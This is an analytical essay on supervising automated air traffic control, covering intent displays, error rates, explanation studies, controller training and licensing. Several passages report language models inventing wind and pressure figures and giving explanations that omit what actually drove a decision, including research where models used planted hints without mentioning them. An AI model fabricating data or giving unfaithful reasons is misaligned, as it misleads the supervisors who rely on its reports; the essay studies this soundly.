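The trajectory sent down by the aircraft sounds the most authoritative. According to the European ATM Master Plan, it contains the planned route, the restrictions stored on board, the flight path calculated by the onboard computer, and speed preferences. It should improve on the predictions of today's tactical tools, which, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, use standard performance values for each aircraft type. These tools may therefore forecast the same climb for a heavily loaded aircraft and a nearly empty one of the same type.

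Even so, the aircraft's predictions can differ from the ground system's without an error in either, because their computers use different performance models and weather forecasts. The aircraft can also transmit two conflicting intents at once. For example, the flight computer's plan may include a climb to 36,000 feet while the pilot has set the autopilot to stop at 34,000.

A display may also switch from one kind of intent to another without looking any different. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a conflict detector from TAPAS, a European research project. While an aircraft followed its flight plan, the detector checked for conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead along that plan. If the aircraft strayed, the detector projected its path from the deviation instead. Switching is sensible, but the second forecast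 is closer to a guess. Suppose a pilot flying at 480 knots turns 20 degrees to avoid a storm and resumes a parallel course after three minutes. Ten minutes after the first turn, a projection based on that turn would put the aircraft about 19 nautical miles too far to one side.

The automation's own plan is the best guide to what the software will do, but not necessarily to what the aircraft will do. Kent and colleagues explain that Mallard, for example, makes a new plan if the conditions for an instruction never arise. A turn shown on the supervisor's screen may therefore never happen.

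### One aircraft, two levels

Suppose BAW123 is at 30,000 feet and the software clears it to 33,000, so that it will pass 1,000 feet below AEU666 in two minutes. The pilot acknowledges the instruction correctly but sets the autopilot to 34,000, which is AEU666's level. BAW123 climbs at 2,000 feet a minute. Twelve seconds later, the sources show the following:

| Source | What it shows for BAW123 |
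|---|---|
| Filed plan | 36,000 feet at the sector exit |
| Clearance stored on the ground | 33,000 feet |
| Level selected on the autopilot | 34,000 feet |
| Radar | 30,400 feet, climbing |

A program that merges these into one line will probably show 33,000 feet, because aircraft nearly always level off where they should and the radar track fits either level for another 78 seconds. The display then reads "BAW123 climbing to 33,000 feet, will pass below AEU666", and the supervisor has no reason to look further.

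The merged line is usually right, but it is much less reliable when the selected level appears to differ from the clearance. Suppose a pilot selects the wrong level in one climb out of 1,000, and a data fault makes a correct selection look wrong in another one out of 1,000. "Will level off as cleared" is then true of 999 climbs in 1,000, but of only half the climbs with an apparent mismatch. A merging program would present it as a confident statement even in those climbs.

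With the sources kept apart, the supervisor could have seen "cleared 33,000, selected 34,000" almost as soon as the pilot made the mistake, leaving nearly 90 seconds to call the aircraft before it climbed through 33,000 feet. IFALPA's *Downlink of pilot selected levels* (2019), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, describes an alert that several control units already use. It goes off when the level selected in the cockpit differs from the cleared level stored in the ground system.

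Monitoring the aircraft's actual level gives a much later warning. *Cleared Level Adherence Monitoring (CLAM)* describes an alert that compares the actual level with the clearance, normally with a tolerance of 200 feet. BAW123 would trigger it at 33,200 feet, 96 seconds into the climb, when the vertical gap to AEU666 had shrunk to 800 feet. The UK CAA's *Level busts* warns controllers that the displayed level also lags slightly behind the real one in a climb or descent. If the radar updates every 12 seconds, BAW123 climbs 400 feet between updates.

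Keeping sources apart also creates false alarms. ICAO's *Analysis of False SFL Mismatch Alarm in ATM Automation System* reports several in Chengdu, China, where the radar had passed on wrong data about the selected level. In the case it examines, the controller had given no new instruction and checked with the crew by radio. An alert can also be false when a controller has given an instruction by voice but not yet entered it. Software that sends its own instructions would avoid most errors of this kind, but a supervisor who stepped in by radio could cause them again.

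Some sources are also reliable only in certain phases of flight. UKFSC, a British flight safety body, describes how NATS checked the air pressure settings that aircraft send down, which affect the altitude their instruments show. NATS found the data good enough for aircraft descending into the London area, but not for departures, because of known faults on some aircraft at higher levels. A program that gave pressure settings one overall reliability score would miss this difference.

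Europe plans at least one such comparison. Under the European ATM Master Plan, ground systems would check the route the aircraft sends down against the expected route and warn the controller of any inconsistency. That warning would be an exception flag, and its advantage over a merged line is that it shows the supervisor that the sources differ.

### Three wrong statements a shift

A supervisor might read 300 statements of intent in a shift. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, three will be wrong on average, and they will look exactly like the correct ones. The chance of a shift with no wrong statements is about 5 per cent.

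Checking every statement against its sources, at 10 seconds each, would take 50 minutes, or almost 17 minutes for every error found. Few people would keep that up, so automation bias is likely even among conscientious supervisors.

Marking the doubtful statements would help considerably. If the software marks 30 of the 300 statements and these include two of the three errors, the supervisor can check them in five minutes and is left with one error among the 270 unmarked statements. But this works only if the software tends to mark the statements it gets wrong. If it merges BAW123's two levels into one line with high confidence, it won't mark that line.

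The three errors may also occur together. A storm could make several filed plans out of date within minutes, so a display that averages 99 per cent accuracy over a month might do much worse during the storm, when the supervisor relies on it most.

### Old words and missing voices

A written statement can become false while it is still on the screen. If the software writes "BAW123 passing 31,000 feet" and the supervisor reads it 30 seconds later, the aircraft, if climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, is already at 32,000. Unlike a radar label, which updates automatically, a sentence stays the same until the software rewrites it. Each statement therefore needs to show the time of its oldest source as well as the time of writing, because the software may have just written it from a pilot request made two minutes earlier.

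Text also leaves out how someone spoke. A pilot who reads back a level slowly, in a questioning tone, gives the controller a reason to repeat it. "BAW123 acknowledged 33,000" reads the same whether the pilot was certain or confused, and an urgent request may look like a routine one. Data link already removes these cues, so the loss isn't unique to AI.

How much this matters is unclear. Voice can also give false reassurance, as it would if BAW123's pilot had clearly read back 33,000 feet and then selected 34,000. A sensible compromise would be to keep the original recording one click away from any summary of a radio call.

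### Fluent language models

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, by Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), suggests what a language model might add to these problems. They had nine models play the controller for a small aircraft's tour of the San Francisco Bay, a flight with 36 exchanges, and compared the replies with what the real controllers had said. They varied the length of the instructions given to the model, whether it saw a transcript of another flight, and whether its conversation history contained its own replies or the real controllers'.

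Another language model scored a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. The averages were about 4.1 for handling call signs and 4.1 for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who rated 180 of the replies gave 3.8 for correctness where the model gave 2.9, but also ranked correctness lowest. The expert could see the model's scores, which may have made the two sets of ratings more similar. The models that wrote the replies sounded like controllers much more consistently than they gave the right instruction. A supervisor could miss these errors, because people tend to check fluent text less carefully.

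In the detailed results, some models given the longest and strictest instructions kept answering "Roger", and in one case missed a required handover to another airport. Replacing the model's earlier replies with the real ones largely fixed this. A display that builds each summary on the previous one could carry an early mistake forward in the same way, so it should build each one from the original data instead.

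But real history also lowered the models' average score for avoiding invented information, from 2.9 to 2.4. After seeing real controllers mention winds and pressure settings, the models mentioned them too, but made up the numbers. A summary of BAW123's climb could likewise include a plausible wind that no source had reported.

An automatic check of the text's overall meaning probably wouldn't catch such errors. Ghazanfari and colleagues tried a common measure of similarity in meaning and found that it had almost no relation to the judge's scores for individual replies, because all air traffic messages are alike in meaning. For example, "climbing to 33,000" and "climbing to 34,000" are nearly the same sentence. A useful check would extract each call sign, level and time and compare it with the source.

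This experiment tested the models on giving instructions, which is harder than summarising known facts, and they had no live traffic data. It also covered a single flight, and companies have since released stronger models. Its scores therefore can't show how often a current model would misstate an aircraft's intent. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) lists similar weaknesses in earlier work, including invented content, poor recall and sensitivity to the wording of the request. It also describes a safer arrangement in which a conventional program finds the solutions and the language model may only filter or rank them. In an equivalent intent display, the model would choose which facts to show and in what order, and conventional software would fill in the numbers.

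### What controllers did with explanations

Designers often propose to solve these problems by showing the supervisor the reasons for the software's predictions and suggestions, which should make them easier to judge. Three European projects tried this with controllers, and researchers later interviewed controllers to find out whether they wanted explanations at all.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports the experiment from MAHALO, the most carefully controlled of the three. The second project, TAPAS, presented its conflict tool to controllers at three levels of automation. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) compares three displays for the third project, ARTIMATION. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the interviews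 ("ATCO" means air traffic controller).

| Study | People | Acceptance | Understanding, as rated or described by users | Detection of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westin and colleagues | 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of them in the final data | More information had no significant overall effect and tended to lower acceptance | No clear gain from more information | No test |
| Valle and colleagues | Spanish controllers, number not reported | Controllers tended to accept solutions that worked, even if they would have chosen others | Quick, with little wish for further explanation | Controllers noticed the malfunction in every run that had one |
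| Hurter and colleagues | 21 people, about half experienced controllers and half students | The display without an explanation was the most acceptable | Better without an explanation than with the fullest one | No test |
| Fennedy and colleagues | 8 controllers from four countries | All eight would accept advice that matched their own view | No test | No test |

In MAHALO, the controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, software suggested headings for similar conflicts over 18 runs. Some suggestions imitated the controller's own habits, some imitated the group's, and the rest came from a program that ignored both. The controllers saw a line showing the new heading, the line plus a diagram of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict, or the line, the diagram and a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

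Westin and colleagues had expected more information to make controllers more positive. They convincingly attribute the opposite trend to controllers being able to see the planned distance and compare it with the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual spacing was close to the program's typically kept the planned distance, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

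That looks more like informed disagreement than a failure of the display. It also means acceptance is a poor measure of whether a display gives a true picture, since a false but persuasive explanation could be accepted very often.

MAHALO also showed a limit to inferring intent from past behaviour. When controllers met the same conflict six times, most of them varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far. In one scenario, controllers even rated the independent program's suggestions as closer to their own way of working than the suggestions modelled on it. If people are this inconsistent, a model that predicts a pilot's or controller's actions from their past behaviour will sometimes be wrong, however much data it has.

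Hurter and colleagues showed people a 45-second traffic video and then a solution to the conflict in it. The simplest display drew only the solution. A second added green and red areas for the safe and dangerous paths that the software had explored, and a third showed the solution in steps, with alternatives. All the experienced controllers preferred the simplest display, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Students were more open to the coloured areas and trusted the software more, but they also most often said that a different solution made them doubt their own. Some participants worried that controllers who came to trust such tools might carry out suggestions without checking them.

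That experiment measured understanding by whether controllers agreed with statements such as "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated". People can feel that they understand a simple picture because it leaves out the difficult parts. So the result is good evidence that controllers find long explanations a nuisance in live work, but weak evidence that they understand the software better without them.

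A study by Fennedy and colleagues helps show when an explanation is worth the time. All eight controllers wanted one for writing a report afterwards, and six wanted one for learning from the software or for working out why it had treated two similar cases differently. Only one controller wanted an explanation when they agreed with the advice, compared with about half when they disagreed. Yet they ranked report writing among the least important of the 11 purposes and safety as the most important, though with eight people the differences in ranking weren't statistically significant. For live traffic, they suggested showing a few keywords and a "Why?" button.

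The TAPAS result on malfunctions is the only one in the table about catching errors. It is encouraging, and a small step towards the takeover trial that the research needs. But Valle and colleagues don't report how many runs included malfunctions, what went wrong in them or how quickly the controllers noticed. The exercise lasted three days, so no controller had used the system for months without seeing it fail. Valle and colleagues attribute the success to well-trained controllers, and some of those controllers feared that years of monitoring would erode their skill.

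### Reasons that don't match the decision

A clear explanation can still be false. Suppose the software turns AEU666 left to avoid a third aircraft, but the display reads "turning left to pass behind BAW123". The supervisor sees that BAW123 has already gone by, decides that the turn is unnecessary and cancels it. AEU666 then flies towards the third aircraft, so in this case giving no explanation would have been safer.

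Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. How likely this is depends on where the explanation comes from. The reason Mallard gives for an instruction is a record of the rule and condition that produced the instruction, so it should be faithful if the record is complete. ARTIMATION's coloured areas came from solutions the software had tried, although these were smoothed into a picture.

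TAPAS used a less direct method in its flow-planning tool, which delays flights to prevent overloaded sectors. A neural network chose the delays. A decision tree, trained to imitate the network, supplied the explanations, because people can read a tree but not the network. If the tree matched, say, 95 per cent of the network's choices, in the other 5 per cent it would be explaining a decision the network hadn't made. Even when the two agreed, they might have relied on different facts.

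A language model that writes an explanation after the event has the same problem, more severely. Given only the instruction and the traffic picture, it will produce a reason that fits both, and several reasons may fit. Outside aviation, researchers test models by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the stated reasons mention it. Models have often used the hint without mentioning it. These results justify caution about air traffic displays, but they do not measure how such displays would perform.

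Testers could easily adapt the same test by adding a storm to the data. They would then check whether the software changes AEU666's turn and whether its explanation includes the storm. If the turn changes but the explanation doesn't include the storm, the explanation is leaving out something that affected the turn.

Two of the controllers that Fennedy and colleagues interviewed liked the idea that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me". An explanation written to protect someone may mislead an investigator about why that person acted, even if every detail is accurate.

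### The best case for a single line

The best argument for these displays is speed. After a software failure, a supervisor would need about ten minutes to attend to 40 aircraft one by one. A display that correctly picked out the six needing an instruction in the next five minutes would cut this to 90 seconds. If the display ran separately from the failed software, it could stand in for the handover that a colleague going off shift would give.

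Some evidence supports this. Controllers in TAPAS said the table of conflicts and proposed actions helped them grasp a conflict quickly. ARTIMATION's participants were lukewarm about whether each display improved their awareness of the conflict, with average scores between 3.0 and 3.2 out of 5. Neither project measured how quickly someone could rebuild the picture of a whole sector.

Supporters can also point out that a supervisor without the display has an imperfect picture too. Someone who reads four sources for each of 40 aircraft will run out of time, misread some of the sources and have to combine some of the information in their head. A display with three errors in 300 statements may well be more accurate than a tired person doing this work.

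But errors do the most harm during a takeover. If a summary contains 40 statements, each with a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the supervisor would start about a third of takeovers with at least one false statement. Accuracy could also be lower then, because whatever broke the automation may have affected the display's data. So the summary is probably most useful for deciding which aircraft to look at first. Before giving an instruction, the supervisor should still see the cleared level, the selected level and the radar track for the aircraft concerned.

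### Planting errors

Testing whether a display gives a true picture requires putting false statements in it and seeing whether supervisors catch them. Asking supervisors whether they like or understand the display can't answer this question.

Licensed controllers would supervise the same simulated traffic with one of three displays. The first would keep the sources apart, the second would merge them into one line, and the third would merge them while they agreed and show their separate values when they didn't. Each shift would include about 300 statements and three planted errors, which matches the expected error rate. The errors should vary, and could include a wrongly selected level, a plan that a storm has made out of date, and a correct instruction with a false reason.

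The researchers should count how many errors supervisors catch before separation is at risk, and how often supervisors challenge a true statement. To test the main benefit that supporters claim, the researchers should also stop the automation in a separate exercise and measure how long supervisors take to give the first correct instructions with each display.

If supervisors caught 80 per cent of the errors with separate sources and 50 per cent with a merged line, testing about 39 people per display would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, counting one error per person. Several providers working together could easily recruit that many. The third display would be the most interesting, because it might keep most of the speed of a single line. It would still miss errors that all the sources share, such as a faulty altimeter reading, so some of the planted errors should be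 of that kind.

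## What training would have to cover

A supervisor of automated traffic has to stay skilled at resolving conflicts, even though the job rarely requires it. Suppose a controller works 200 shifts a year and resolves 20 conflicts a shift, or 4,000 a year. If automation takes over 95 per cent of them, the controller resolves one a shift, or 200 a year.

When controllers handle fewer conflicts, overlapping conflicts become disproportionately rare. If each conflict needs five minutes of attention and they arise at random times, a controller with 20 a shift has about five overlapping pairs. A controller who averages one a shift has an overlapping pair about once in 70 shifts, or three times a year. Reducing conflicts by a factor of 20 therefore reduces overlaps by a factor of about 400. Controllers get the least practice at deciding which of two problems to deal with first, a skill they would need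 immediately if the automation failed in heavy traffic.

Real failures are even rarer. This controller is at the screen for about 14 per cent of the year. If the automation fails seriously once every two years, they will be on duty for a failure about once every 15 years, so hardly anyone would learn to take over from experience.

### How fast the skill fades

Nobody knows how fast supervisors would lose the ability to take over, because nobody does the job yet. IFATCA warns of "skill fade" but doesn't measure it. Its 2025 paper cites a survey in which 78 per cent of workers agreed, at least partly, that relying heavily on AI tools could limit their creativity or productivity. The survey recorded opinions about work in general and didn't measure how fast skills decline.

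Other trades offer better clues about how skills fade without practice. Simulator research suggests that airline pilots retain their hand-flying skills fairly well through long periods of automated flight, but lose more of the thinking skills that go with them, such as keeping track of position without a map display. People trained in resuscitation can lose much of the skill within months. Neither finding transfers directly to air traffic control, but the pilots' pattern would be a serious problem for controllers, because their work is nearly all thinking.

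IFATCA's policy is that controllers should take a refresher course at least once a year. In its 2024 review, IFATCA proposed that they also practise automation failures and fallback procedures at least yearly, and suggested that more frequent training would make them confident enough to manage such situations. Confidence is a poor target for training, since people who monitor traffic can overrate their own awareness.

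The benefit of more frequent training depends on how quickly supervisors lose the skill. Suppose 95 per cent could handle a takeover just after training and 75 per cent a year later, with a steady decline between. Yearly training would keep an average of 85 per cent ready, quarterly training 92.5 per cent, and monthly training about 94 per cent. If most of the loss came in the first three months, though, a yearly course would leave supervisors unready for most of the year.

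Providers could measure quite cheaply how much controllers retain between refreshers. They would randomly assign controllers to gaps of three, six or twelve months, and start each refresher with an unannounced simulated failure, before any coaching.

Finding the time may be harder, even though a four-hour session every quarter takes only about 1.3 per cent of this controller's hours at the screen. More than 41 per cent of certified American controllers work 10-hour days, six days a week, according to the Office of Rep. Jayapal's *FAA ATC Working Conditions Letter* (2026). A provider that short of staff would be tempted to cancel training first.

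### Forecasts of the skills needed

*Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (Voller and Low, 2004) sets out and tests a EUROCONTROL framework, the most systematic method for forecasting how automation will change the skills controllers need. An analyst lists a new tool's functions, such as predicting flight paths. The framework's tables link those functions to the mental processes they affect, then to the controller's tasks, and finally to the knowledge and skills behind each task. The result is a list of skills that might change, and the analyst still has to judge which ones will.

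In June 2002, seven controllers in France tested the framework's predictions for a data link system. At least one controller noticed each of the 35 predicted changes, and four or more noticed 26 of them. Voller and Low called this very encouraging. But the controllers also reported eight changes that the framework had not predicted, and four or more noticed seven of those. The framework had therefore predicted 26 of the 33 changes (79 per cent) that most of the controllers noticed.

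All seven controllers said the system had changed how they used notes and physical cues as reminders. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a sector especially needs such reminders, but may have got out of the habit of making them.

The controllers used less radio phraseology and handled fewer flight strips, but they checked displays and their colleagues' actions more. Testing took only two days, so some of the extra checking may have come from unfamiliarity.

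The framework has a more basic weakness when the human is the backup. Voller and Low suggest that controllers might no longer need to detect conflicts if a detection tool fully succeeded. A supervisor who has to take over when the tool fails still needs that skill, even if they rarely use it. EUROCONTROL covered recovery from failures in a separate report, but a training plan has to combine that material with the framework. Otherwise the plan will leave out skills that aren't used in routine work but matter most in an emergency.

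AUTOPACE, a European research project, focused on the supervisor's state of mind. SESAR JU says the results point to two kinds of psychological training in addition to technical training. Cognitive training would teach supervisors to monitor the system properly. Non-cognitive training, such as biofeedback, would teach them to recognise when their performance is slipping and respond.

Biofeedback addresses a real gap, given how badly monitoring controllers judged their own awareness, but it may not close it. A supervisor might learn to spot tiredness and still not notice that they have lost track of six aircraft. The project's backers describe its results as ready for applied research, which is fair because the idea is promising but still needs a trial.

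Two newer efforts are broader. IFATCA's 2025 list includes data analysis, systems thinking and critical assessment of AI proposals, but it draws more on general writing about education and AI than on a study of controllers at work. The *Skill Transformation Map* (2025), from another European project, Engage 2, uses backcasting, which means imagining a future and working back to what people would need to reach it. One of its four scenarios covers digitalisation, automation and AI. Such a forecast depends on imagining the right future, because a supervisor who never has to take over needs quite different skills from one who does.

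Selection has the same problem. *Congress Asked Whether the Air Traffic Controller Test Works* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the US transportation department's inspector general has announced an audit of the aptitude test that every new American controller must pass. Congress had already ordered the FAA to review the test. If it is unclear how well the test picks people for today's job, it is unlikely to be a reliable guide to who would supervise well.

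### A syllabus with pass marks

These forecasts and the known failure modes suggest eight training topics. The pass marks below are illustrative, and a provider would have to adjust them after trials.

| Topic | Exercise | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Design limits | Sort 20 traffic situations into those the software can handle and those it can't, including some that would raise no flag | Finds every case outside the limits, with no more than two false alarms |
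| Flags and base rates | Supervise a long session with about ten false flags for each real one | Acts on every real flag in time and checks each false one before dismissing it |
| Intent against raw data | BAW123's display reads "climbing to 33,000 feet", but its crew has selected 34,000 | Calls the crew before the aircraft passes 33,000 feet |
| When to intervene | Watch ten developing conflicts, of which the software solves five late and leaves five unsolved | Steps in on all five failures while there is time to manoeuvre, and leaves at least four of the others alone |
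| Takeover at high traffic | The automation stops without warning at the planned peak | Separation holds until traffic is down to the manual limit |
| Degraded modes | One function, such as the visual conflict alert, stops silently | Notices the loss, says what no longer works and changes the spacing accordingly |
| Handing back | The software restarts after 15 minutes of control by voice | Every stored instruction matches what the crew is flying before the software resumes control |
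| Manual practice | Control a sector at its manual limit with basic tools | Meets the standard for a working controller |

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has a competence framework that covers degraded modes. As IFATCA sets it out, controllers should detect that equipment has degraded, assess the effect, follow the prescribed procedure and create a solution when no procedure exists. Examiners could use these four as marking criteria, but they include no time limit for detecting the problem, so a provider would still have to set one.

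To understand the design limits, a supervisor mainly needs to know which facts the software lacks. If the software has no record of radio requests or of a local descent rule, the supervisor can watch for problems involving them. Teaching this doesn't require a course in machine learning. IFATCA says controllers don't want training in how to program the system, though it leaves open how much of the theory they should know. It draws a comparison with radar, whose principles controllers learn without learning to build one.

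To check intent, controllers also need some knowledge of cockpits. The FAA has reinstated a programme that lets them ride on the flight deck of commercial, general aviation and military aircraft. Watching a crew set a level and then change it would probably help them understand a mismatch between two numbers on a screen better than a lecture would.

Simulator time is expensive, so instructors have good reason to fill it with emergencies, but this can easily teach trainees that every flag is real and every session contains a failure. A provider could use announced drills to teach trainees to handle emergencies, and test their attention with a surprise failure in perhaps one ordinary session out of five. Trainees could spend the uneventful sessions on manual practice or on sorting false flags.

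The intervention exercise has to penalise unnecessary action as well as missed failures. If examiners counted only missed failures, trainees would learn to step in every time, even when the software was about to act.

When a supervisor takes over 40 aircraft from the automation, the first job is usually to stop neighbouring sectors from sending more, unless a conflict is only a minute or two away. Each minute of delay keeps the sector above its manual limit for another minute. A trainee who starts by solving conflicts in order might handle each one well and still end up overwhelmed.

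Handing aircraft back to the software after an outage is easy to neglect because the emergency seems to be over. During the outage, the controller has given instructions by voice and may not have entered them all. If one stored instruction in 20 is wrong and the sector holds 40 aircraft, there is an 87 per cent chance that the software has the wrong instruction for at least one of them. The trainee should therefore return aircraft in small groups, checking the stored instructions for each group first.

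Controllers could practice manual control on live traffic, but the provider would have to keep the sector at its manual limit during each session. An hour of normal traffic would give the controller about three conflicts. Night sessions would reduce capacity less, but light traffic rarely produces overlapping conflicts, which most need practice and for which simulators are better.

### Newcomers, converts and their instructors

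Today's controllers already have the manual skill, so their conversion training could concentrate on design limits, flags, intent and intervention. IFATCA wants training to accompany each stage of a new system. It says that until everyone has enough hands-on experience, proficiency largely determines how much traffic people can safely handle. A provider that followed this advice would increase traffic in steps as its staff improved.

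Executive and planning controllers should train together. In the 2002 data link trial, planners could deal directly with aircraft. Controllers said this could improve cooperation but also confuse the two roles. A supervisor and an assistant who both try to rescue BAW123 would face the same confusion over roles.

Newcomers are a harder case because they have no manual skills to maintain. Initial training has to teach them manual control first, and they probably need a period of controlling real traffic manually before they supervise, though how long is unknown. A provider that automates every busy sector would have nowhere for them to get this experience, which is an argument for keeping a few sectors manual even if software could run them.

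Refresher training would concentrate on taking over from the automation, handing control back to it, working in degraded modes and controlling traffic manually. Under IFATCA's policy, the refresher course should not affect whether a controller remains validated for the job. This protects honest practice, since people who fear for their jobs may hide their weaknesses, but it also means that failing an exercise has no formal consequence. A reasonable compromise would be to attach no consequences to individual results, use the group's results to set traffic limits, and test controllers separately for the licence.

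Instructors will lose the skill too. If controllers work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, half of those who learned on fully manual traffic will have left within 15 years of the change. Their replacements may never have worked a full sector by hand. Instructors would need more manual practice than their trainees, and the provider should make them pass the takeover exercise too.

Instructors would also need a new way to assess trainee supervisors. They can hear a controller give a bad instruction, but a supervisor who is following the traffic looks much like one who is daydreaming. Willems and Truitt's method of phoning controllers with questions about the traffic would work well. An instructor could ask which aircraft will next need a descent and time the answer.

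### Training on last Tuesday's traffic

A conventional simulator can already run most of these exercises. A digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that uses data from that system, could make them more varied and more like the sector the trainee will work.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Bluebird's simulation of British en-route airspace. The simulation can replay historical radar tracks, instructions and weather between 19,500 and 66,000 feet in the area that the London centre controls. It can also generate new flight paths that reflect the variation in how real aircraft climb and descend, and language models can write scenarios for it.

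An instructor could replay a busy hour of recorded traffic and stop the automation halfway through. The real pilots never heard the trainee's instructions, so from that point the digital twin has to predict how each aircraft would have responded. It could also run the same hour again with slower climbs or a different wind, so that trainees couldn't pass by remembering the answer.

Project Bluebird built the twin to train AI agents, and Keane and colleagues list human training only as a potential use. They don't yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate and realistic enough even for its intended uses. It simplifies the lower airspace around London and leaves out military flights unless they affect civil traffic.

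A twin for training supervisors would also need realistic faults, including late radar updates, wrong selected levels and pilots who mishear. If the twin moves aircraft with the same model that the automation uses to predict their movements, every aircraft will fly as predicted and trainees will never see a wrong prediction. The twin should therefore use a different flight model, or add the errors that analysts have found in real recordings.

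### Training for SMART

The problem is easier with SMART, the FAA's flow-planning tool, because its users have time to discuss its recommendations. Even so, training became one of the main complaints about it.

In their letter of 9 October, the lawmakers wrote that, according to several sources, frontline staff had only a few days' notice of the tool or none (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked what training staff had received and how much weight staff should give to SMART's recommendations. They also asked whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and how the FAA recorded overrides. These questions are sensible because staff can't be trained to override a tool until someone has decided when they are allowed to do so.

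*Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes Ocasio-Cortez as saying that air traffic control "leaves zero margin for error". Her claim is too strong for a planning tool, but the lawmakers were right to raise the issue of automation bias among overworked staff.

The lawmakers also cited M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. By their account, it classifies AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact with an independent review, and give operators sufficient training. The lawmakers asked for the written determination if the department had decided that SMART wasn't high-impact or had waived any of these steps.

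It is arguable whether SMART counts as high-impact. The FAA could say it doesn't, because SMART feeds nothing directly into the air traffic control system. But its recommendations influence how much traffic reaches each controller, and an agency that trained its staff properly would lose very little by treating it as high-impact. The word "sufficient" is loose enough that a short briefing could count as training.

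The FAA has disclosed more about the tool than about the training. General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026) includes officials' description of what specialists see on the screen, but gives no details of the course's length, content or testing. Ryan reported that on 24 November, two weeks after the national rollout, House Democrats were still asking for details of staff training.

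A useful course could be short. The FAA could show managers 20 past recommendations, including some that moved congestion to another sector, and ask which they would reject and why. It could then compare their answers with what happened. This would teach them when to doubt SMART and give the lawmakers some evidence that the human review works.

### Can training make up for a poor division of work?

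Critics of supervision have good reason to distrust promises of better training. More training is an easy response to an accident, and it shifts responsibility towards the controller. It can't reveal a fault that the system doesn't flag, or give a controller more time when two aircraft are 100 seconds from losing separation. After the Reagan National collision, the NTSB advised clearer alerts first and then training, which is the right order.

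Training can still make a large difference when the workload is near the limit of what a person can handle. Suppose the automation stops in traffic like that of NASA's busier runs, where nearly one conflict a minute arrives at random, and each takes the supervisor 50 seconds. The average conflict waits about 90 seconds before the supervisor starts on it. If practice cuts the time per conflict by a fifth, to 40 seconds, the average wait falls by more than half, to about 34 seconds.

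The same improvement achieves very little once conflicts arrive faster than the supervisor can resolve them. If they arrive twice as fast, the trained supervisor has about 75 seconds of work for every minute, and the backlog grows until traffic falls. So a provider should run the takeover exercise at several traffic levels to find the level at which well-trained people start to fail. If the planned peak is above that level, more simulator training won't be enough, and the provider needs less traffic or an independent backup.

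IFATCA comes close to this rule when it says that, if controllers' skills have deteriorated for lack of training, traffic should be reduced after a system failure to what they can still handle. But a sector with 40 aircraft needs at least 12 minutes to get down to 15, so the limit has to be in force before the failure.

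## What a licence would certify and who is responsible

A controller's licence is evidence that its holder can do a particular job at a particular place. If software separates the aircraft, a supervisor could hold a valid licence and still be out of practice at separating them, a task they might suddenly have to take over. After an accident, a court could treat the licence as proof that the supervisor was able to step in.

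### What controllers have to prove today

ICAO's Annex 1 sets the worldwide minimum. As quoted in ICAO's *ATCO recency requirement extension* (2020), a controller's rating becomes invalid if they haven't used it for a period that the national authority sets, which can't exceed six months. It stays invalid until they re-establish their ability to do the work.

The European Union's Regulation 2015/340 is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes an annotated edition, and EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence* covers the main requirements. A rating names the type of service, such as area control with surveillance, which includes en-route radar work. A unit endorsement permits work in particular sectors or positions at one unit, and lasts three years at most. To keep it, a controller has to:

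- work a minimum number of hours, counted over a period of up to 12 months
- avoid any gap of more than 90 days
- take refresher training
- pass a competence assessment in the three months before the endorsement expires

The provider sets the minimum hours, and the national authority approves them.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) amends these rules, with most changes applying from 1 January 2029. When a safety assessment shows that a change to the system requires conversion training, controllers must complete it before working with the change. Refresher training must cover standard procedures, emergencies and human factors, and must include an examination or assessment. The examination or assessment requirement is in tension with IFATCA's policy that refresher training shouldn't affect whether a controller remains validated, although each provider still writes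 its own procedure for people who fail. Trainees for a rating will have to demonstrate ten competencies together, including separation and conflict resolution, workload management and the handling of non-routine situations.

In the United States, by contrast, the federal rules in eCFR's *Part 65—Certification* cover controllers in towers but not those in en-route centres. A tower controller needs an FAA credential or certificate, which has no expiry date, and a rating for that tower. They must also have worked there for at least three of the previous six months or show that they still meet the requirements, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *§ 65.50*.

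The FAA, as their employer, sets the recent-practice requirement for en-route controllers. Under the FAA's *Section 3. Air Traffic Familiarization/Currency Requirements for En Route/Terminal/System Operations Facilities*, they must work at least 16 hours a month, including an hour on each position they are certified for. Anyone who falls short has to recertify before working traffic again. The FAA could therefore probably redefine practice for supervisors by changing an internal order. That would be quick, but the same agency would be deciding how much practice is enough and trying to fill the shifts.

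### Rules that assume hands-on control

The European rules refer to "exercising the privileges" of a licence and don't require the holder to choose each instruction. Today that makes no difference, because a controller working a sector is controlling its traffic. Several requirements would lose much of their value if the controller were supervising software instead.

| Requirement | What it ensures today | What could happen with a supervisor |
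|---|---|---|
| Minimum hours in the sector | Regular practice at separating aircraft | The supervisor logs the hours without giving an instruction |
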